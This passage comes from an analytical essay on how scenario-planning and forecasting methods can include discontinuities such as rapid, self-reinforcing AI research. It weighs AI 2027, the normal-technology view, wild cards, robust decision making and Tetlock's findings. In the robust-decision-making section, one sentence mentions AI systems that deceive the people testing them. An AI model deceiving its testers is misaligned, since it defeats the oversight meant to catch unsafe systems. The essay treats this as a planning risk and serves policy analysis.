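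Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this consistency across independent methods as a stronger signal. The methods are probably less independent than that suggests, because the same people read and use all of them. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods gave similar dates for automated coding, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The RAND review also largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and does not develop a scenario in which they stall.

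### A curve that bends upwards

Critics of *AI 2027* focused on its timeline model, whose forecast date depends heavily on whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The OECD later used the same rule for its fastest path. Suppose the horizon was one hour in March 2025, the first doubling takes five months, and automated coding needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Automated coding then arrives in October 2029 if the doubling time is constant, in January 2028 if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and in February 2027 if each takes 20 per cent less.

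There is a reason to expect an upward bend at some point. Someone who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a 12-month one, and a system that could handle work of any length would have an infinite horizon. But this doesn't determine when the bend would start or how sharp it would be.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues agreed that this was a huge weakness and preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast today, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, they become 20 times as fast after

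*d* × log₂(19/(*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo treated *u* = 20 as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. His estimates of *u* = 2 and *d* = 5 put that point 21 months away, in May 2028. Starting from *u* = 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, moves the date to September 2027, and starting from *u* = 1.3 moves it to early 2029. The new method is still very uncertain, but experimenters can measure *u* now, whereas nobody can observe in advance how sharply a curve will bend.

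### Long stories and single paths

A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11 per cent. Lifland accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and argues that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. This is a reasonable defence, because the main claim doesn't depend on every step. For example, AI systems could still take over AI research even if the Chinese government never merges its AI projects.

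Writing a scenario one period at a time may also make its dates too early. Suppose each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance of taking three months, a 30 per cent chance of taking six and a 20 per cent chance of taking 18. If the scenario always uses the most likely duration, the five steps take 15 months. But the average total is almost 35 months, and the chance that all five steps take three months is about 3 per cent. Always choosing the most likely outcome leaves out delays, just as it left upheavals out of Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection.

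*AI 2027* is also a limited scenario set. Its two endings branch off after AI systems have taken over most of the research, so a planner who tested a policy against both would never test it against slow progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as one of many possible futures and offered prizes for alternatives. They also publish probability distributions, which cover a much wider range of possibilities than the story, though a minister is more likely to remember the story. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

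Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them clearer but leaves out political resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises a different set of scenarios, in which people gradually lose control to AI, for extending technical trends while assuming that society will not fight back. Jedlička argues that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause a social break before the technology arrives. Forecasts that assume no slowdown would also miss such a break, even if they were accurate about the technology.

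### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for gradual change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, which can happen only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Hospitals and other safety-critical users have good reasons to move even more slowly. So even a sudden jump in what AI can do in the laboratory would affect the economy gradually.

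Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence for continuity in the wider economy rather than assuming it. Sales at three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in 2025, which counts somewhat against their view. But $30 billion in sales is only about a thousandth of American output, so a large share of the economy could still be adopting AI slowly.

The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company builds and uses the tool in the same offices, needs no regulator's permission, and can often check a result by running a program, so most of the barriers that delayed electric factories are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons to expect slow progress in AI research, including that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work and that producing more research does not guarantee more progress. These are serious points, but they concern the returns to research effort and the need for experiments.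 The history of electricity provides no evidence about either, because electric motors were not used to design better ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a discontinuity by definition. In a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team in late 2025, they agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect such systems to take much longer. Both sides also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until then, so most of the predictions that *AI 2027* got right for 2025 do not favour either view. METR's findings at Anthropic are more relevant. If other companies confirm that AI is greatly speeding up their overall progress, defenders of the normal-technology view will need to explain why the effect should stop there. If AI systems take over most of the coding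 and experiments but progress stays at its old pace, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its main mechanism, even if many of its other predictions came true.

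## Can scenario methods be changed to include discontinuities?

Researchers have proposed several ways to include discontinuities in scenario sets. Some would help when a set contains no discontinuity, others when the discontinuity is too mild or when users read about it and then ignore it. There is little evidence for any of them. A review described in fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* found robust evidence for forecasting by people and by statistical models, but little for foresight methods such as scenarios. The reviewers saw this as a reason to be cautious about foresight methods rather than reject them, because people in the field have shown little interest in testing their own methods.

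### Adding wild cards

Planners can add wild cards (improbable events with very large effects) to an existing scenario set and work out how each scenario would change. According to *Playing the Wild Card*, the purpose is to understand the original scenarios better, not to replace them.

*Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023) describes how three researchers found wild cards for European transport. They collected candidates from interviews, brainstorming sessions and publications about the future, then surveyed experts to select 14. The experts rated each card's likelihood over different periods, its effect on each part of the industry and the importance of preparing for it, and suggested early warning signs. The work took a lot of busy people's time, and the researchers did it only once.

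Bengston also sorts wild cards by how easy they are to detect in advance. Public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19. Signs of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor were weak and mixed in with thousands of irrelevant ones. Other events are impossible to foresee, and the only way to prepare for them is to build general resilience, for example by making systems from loosely linked parts so that one failure doesn't spread.

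Automated AI research is more like the pandemic, since experts have discussed it for decades. Planners can therefore add it to a scenario set without much imagination, but they have to decide how fast it would go, and wild card methods offer little help with that. Wild cards also usually describe sudden events, so a card on which AI progress jumped overnight would test the wrong plan if progress actually accelerated smoothly.

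### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan instead of a set of futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Analysts and decision-makers set out a proposed policy, then run a computer model under many different assumptions and record how the policy performs in each run. Next they look for conditions the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. Finally they consider whether possible remedies are worth their cost, and repeat the cycle with an improved policy. Robert Lempert of RAND, a leading proponent, writes that analysts run the model thousands to millions of times. He and his colleagues used scenario discovery to look for weaknesses in the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan, which had to meet strict limits on greenhouse gases.

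*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends this approach for AI policy. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a government plans to have a testing regime running two years after AI systems take over AI research, but the tests will be useless if AI software has improved about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) by then. When AI systems take over the research, software quality is doubling every four months. If that pace continued, software would improve 64-fold in two years and the plan would work.

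Two inputs are uncertain. The first is *r*, the returns to research effort, which determines whether progress accelerates after automation. The second is the computing limit, or the most that research can speed up before automated researchers run short of computers for their experiments. The table shows how many months software takes to improve 1,000-fold under the standard research model, with *λ* set to 1. The plan fails wherever this takes less than 24 months.

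| *r* | Speed-up limited to 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 107.5 |
| 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1.2 | 28.8 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 1.5 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| 2.0 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 11.7 |

The plan fails in eight of the 20 cases, all with *r* at 1.2 or more and a limit of at least 2. The government should prepare for that scenario. The limit is probably more useful to measure than *r*, because raising *r* from 1.5 to 2 when the limit is 2 brings the date forward by less than a month, while raising the limit from 2 to 4 when *r* is 1.5 brings it forward by almost six months. The government could then return to the first step and look for a faster plan. If the tests were ready in 15 months, the plan would fail in only two of the 20 cases.

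This is the best remedy for parameters that are too mild, because the analysts keep increasing the acceleration until the plan fails. The OECD's accelerating path, by contrast, uses an arbitrary 10 per cent. But eight failures in 20 cases do not mean a 40 per cent chance of failure, since nobody has estimated how likely each case is. The number of failures also depends on the ranges the analyst chooses, and an analyst who was sure that *r* could not exceed 1 would have found none. The model also leaves out other dangers, such as AI systems that deceive the people testing them.

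Some evidence suggests that the approach changes people's views. At workshops for a Californian water agency, managers who used decision aids based on scenarios came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. But the European Environment Agency found no study that later checked whether organisations using scenario analysis had ended up with more robust strategies. Lempert led the review team, so he had no obvious reason to overlook favourable evidence.

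### Ranking outcomes by surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed that people rank outcomes by how much each would surprise them, from not at all to complete astonishment. In the procedure Derbyshire sets out, decision-makers imagine the possible outcomes of each strategy, then rate how surprising each outcome would be and how much they would gain or lose from it. For each strategy, they pick out the gain and the loss that most hold their attention, given both size and plausibility, then compare these pairs to choose between strategies.

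The department in the earlier example could spend £100 million to prevent £2 billion of damage from very rapid AI progress. If it waits, the best outcome is saving £100 million, which would surprise nobody, and the worst is £2 billion of damage, which might be mildly surprising. If it prepares, the worst outcome is wasting £100 million. This comparison keeps the extreme loss visible, whereas averaging the outcomes could hide it.

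Surprise ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total. If officials give three outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and then think of a fourth, they must lower at least one of the original figures. With surprise ratings, they can rate the fourth outcome "not surprising" without changing the others. Derbyshire argues that surprise ratings therefore suit decisions where nobody can list every outcome in advance.

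A forecaster could instead reserve some probability for "something else". Shackle objected that this merely admits the list is incomplete, but a planner can use the reserved probability to decide how much money to hold back. Surprise ratings alone can't show whether £100 million is too much to spend. They also depend on how the people giving them see the world at the time. The Dutch futurists who dismissed radical outlooks as implausible would probably have rated them highly surprising too. Derbyshire's case for the method is theoretical, so it is unclear whether people who use it include more discontinuities or prepare for them better.

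### Playing through a break

In a simulation game, players take the roles of governments, companies or armies and respond to events, usually with an umpire who decides which moves are possible. People who have to make decisions in a simulated crisis may take it more seriously than people who read about one, so games are mainly useful for getting scenario users to stop neglecting discontinuities. They can also reveal reactions that a single writer would miss.

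But players have to agree to take part. In 1940, the year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Matthew Ridgway, later an American general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the fleet there. Bengston recounts that fellow officers refused to play it because they considered the attack "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver".

This is a single memorable case. Many other refused games were about attacks that never came, and they left no such story. A game also follows only one path, which depends on the umpire and the players. Organisers can learn how people might react to AI systems taking over AI research, but not how fast the takeover would go. Someone has to set that speed before the game starts, and if it is too slow, the players will practise for a slower crisis than the one they would face.

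### Warning signs and probabilities

Planners can also attach a measurable warning sign to each branch of a scenario set, along with the probability of the branch before and after the sign appears. Suppose they give self-reinforcing AI progress a 20 per cent chance. They choose a sign that would appear by next year with a probability of 60 per cent if the feedback loop were real and 15 per cent if it were not. The sign might be that AI's measured help to researchers is growing faster with each new model. If it appears, the probability of the loop rises to

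(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50 per cent

If the sign does not appear, the probability falls to about 11 per cent. Officials can agree in advance what they will do if it reaches 50 per cent, which makes the branch harder to ignore later.

A warning sign helps only if it leaves enough time to act. In the testing regime example, software improves 1,000-fold within 17 months of the takeover if *r* is 1.5 and the limit is 4. The regime takes 24 months to set up, so for it to be ready by then, the sign would have to appear at least seven months before the takeover. A government that waited for proof that AI systems were doing most of the research would start too late.

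According to Derbyshire, Shell deliberately avoided probabilities because they drew attention to the numbers and discouraged people from examining damaging but unlikely futures. But the European Environment Agency reports that research on climate scenarios found probabilities more useful when the scenarios differ in a few measurable ways and have many different users, and less useful for detailed stories written for a small group. AI scenario sets for governments have many users, and the pace of progress is at least partly measurable, so the case for including probabilities is fairly strong.

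Expert forecasts will be less reliable for the most extreme branches. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' advantage in forecasting grew on the assumption that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but disappeared on the assumption that there had been a nuclear war. Expertise in the present world may be of little use after a large enough discontinuity.

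### Generating scenarios by computer

A workshop usually produces a handful of scenarios, but a computer can search far more. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that does this. The analyst lists the events that could happen, the conditions each one requires, its effects, and the aims of the actors involved. The program then finds every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events and writes one sequence of events for each. It rejects a sequence if it contradicts itself, if actors do things for no reason, or if it ends in an outcome the organisation already expects. The last rule automatically excludes the surprise-free projection.

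Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With sequences of up to five events, the program produced eight scenarios, which between them put five pairs at war. Within five years, three of those pairs had fought, counting brief exchanges of strikes as wars, and none of the other ten had.

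Someone choosing five pairs at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, were already obvious candidates to an informed person in January 2021. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

Their study of shipping shows what such a program misses. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The model didn't include a railway, so no scenario could contain this. The scenarios for the Suez Canal did include ships diverting around Africa, but not the factory stoppages that followed in Europe, because a scenario would have needed more than five events to reach them.

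An analyst who used the program for AI would have to add "AI systems take over AI research" to the list of events by hand. The program would also have to represent gradual change as steps between a few fixed levels, so it would capture self-reinforcing growth only crudely. Automation therefore helps mainly when scenario sets leave out breaks, and only with breaks that somebody has already thought of or that arise from combinations of listed events.

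AI agents may soon make this work much faster. The developer of one such agent, *Deep Future*, says it completed a strategic analysis, including scenarios and early warning signs, in 15 minutes instead of the usual several days. This claim is only about speed, and a department could easily end up with hundreds of scenarios and no better idea of which ones matter.

### When imagining more makes judgement worse

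All these proposals encourage people to imagine more breaks, or imagine them in more detail. Tetlock tested how this affects experts' judgement, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

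The increase was largest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many ideas. Foxes are usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but here their probabilities added up to 2.09. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. The hedgehogs made smaller errors in this case because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

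For example, an expert might give Canada's break-up a 20 per cent chance and its survival 80 per cent. Asked about six detailed routes to a break-up, the expert finds each one fairly believable and gives it 10 per cent. The routes add up to 60 per cent, which makes 140 together with the 80 per cent for survival. If the expert scales everything back to 100, the break-up has a 43 per cent chance, more than double the original figure, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Tetlock's foxes did something similar, and after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

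Probabilities that add up to more than 1 are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against imagining breaks, because Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts take a break-up more seriously was bound to worsen their scores. In a country that did break up, the same exercise might have improved them. The exercise could also help people who start with too low a probability for a discontinuity, because it would raise their estimate. But they would be right by luck, since the size of the increase depends on how many routes somebody wrote down.

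Training may reduce the problem. In a later forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, Tetlock's team taught some forecasters to consider more futures while checking that their probabilities did not add up to more than 1 and that they were not predicting too much change. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this as a rare case in which training against bias helped. A scenario team could similarly estimate the probability of a break before anyone writes a story about it, then require a reason for any later change to the estimate.

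### Costs, credibility and the choice of surprises

| Change to the method | Main problem it addresses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild cards | Absence | Experts' time to find and rate them | No guide to size, and a focus on sudden events |
| Robust decision making | Mild parameters | Building a model and choosing ranges | Finds only failures that the model allows |
| Potential surprise | Absence | Discussion time | Depends on what people already find believable |
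| Simulation games | Neglect by users | Decision-makers' time | One path per game, at a speed set in advance |
| Warning signs with probabilities | Neglect by users | Continuous measurement | The sign may come too late |
| Automated generation | Absence | Listing every event and its conditions | Leaves out events that nobody listed |

None of these methods has a natural limit on how many surprises to include. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) suggests solar flares that destroy satellite communications, nearly limitless fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, a synthetic biology accident and a chain reaction of space debris. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future held a public writing competition about such events, and the judges received 132 stories. Even 14 wild cards allow 16,384 combinations.

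Planners can limit the list by looking at actions instead of events. The Strategist proposes asking what an organisation would regret not having done, and favouring actions that make sense in many of the scenarios. If ten independent events each have a 2 per cent chance of happening, preparation for any one of them will probably be wasted, but a measure that helps in all ten has about an 18 per cent chance of being useful. Planners can leave out any event, even a dramatic one, that would not change a decision.

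A shorter list also helps credibility. Bengston cites a futurist's observation that experts may consider an event probable while the people who need to act on it find it hard to believe. Automated AI research fits this description, and officials may take it less seriously if it is listed alongside solar flares and space debris. They are more likely to accept it if it is presented as a main scenario with a stated cause, a calculated speed and a list of measurements that would count against it.

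Governments can fail to act even on credible scenarios. The Strategist argues that planners had undoubtedly considered a new land war in Europe before 2022, but that defence reviews did not provide enough resources to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Better scenarios would not have fixed this shortfall. A government could reduce the risk of failing to act by deciding in advance what measured result will trigger the release of money or staff, and who will have the authority to act on it.
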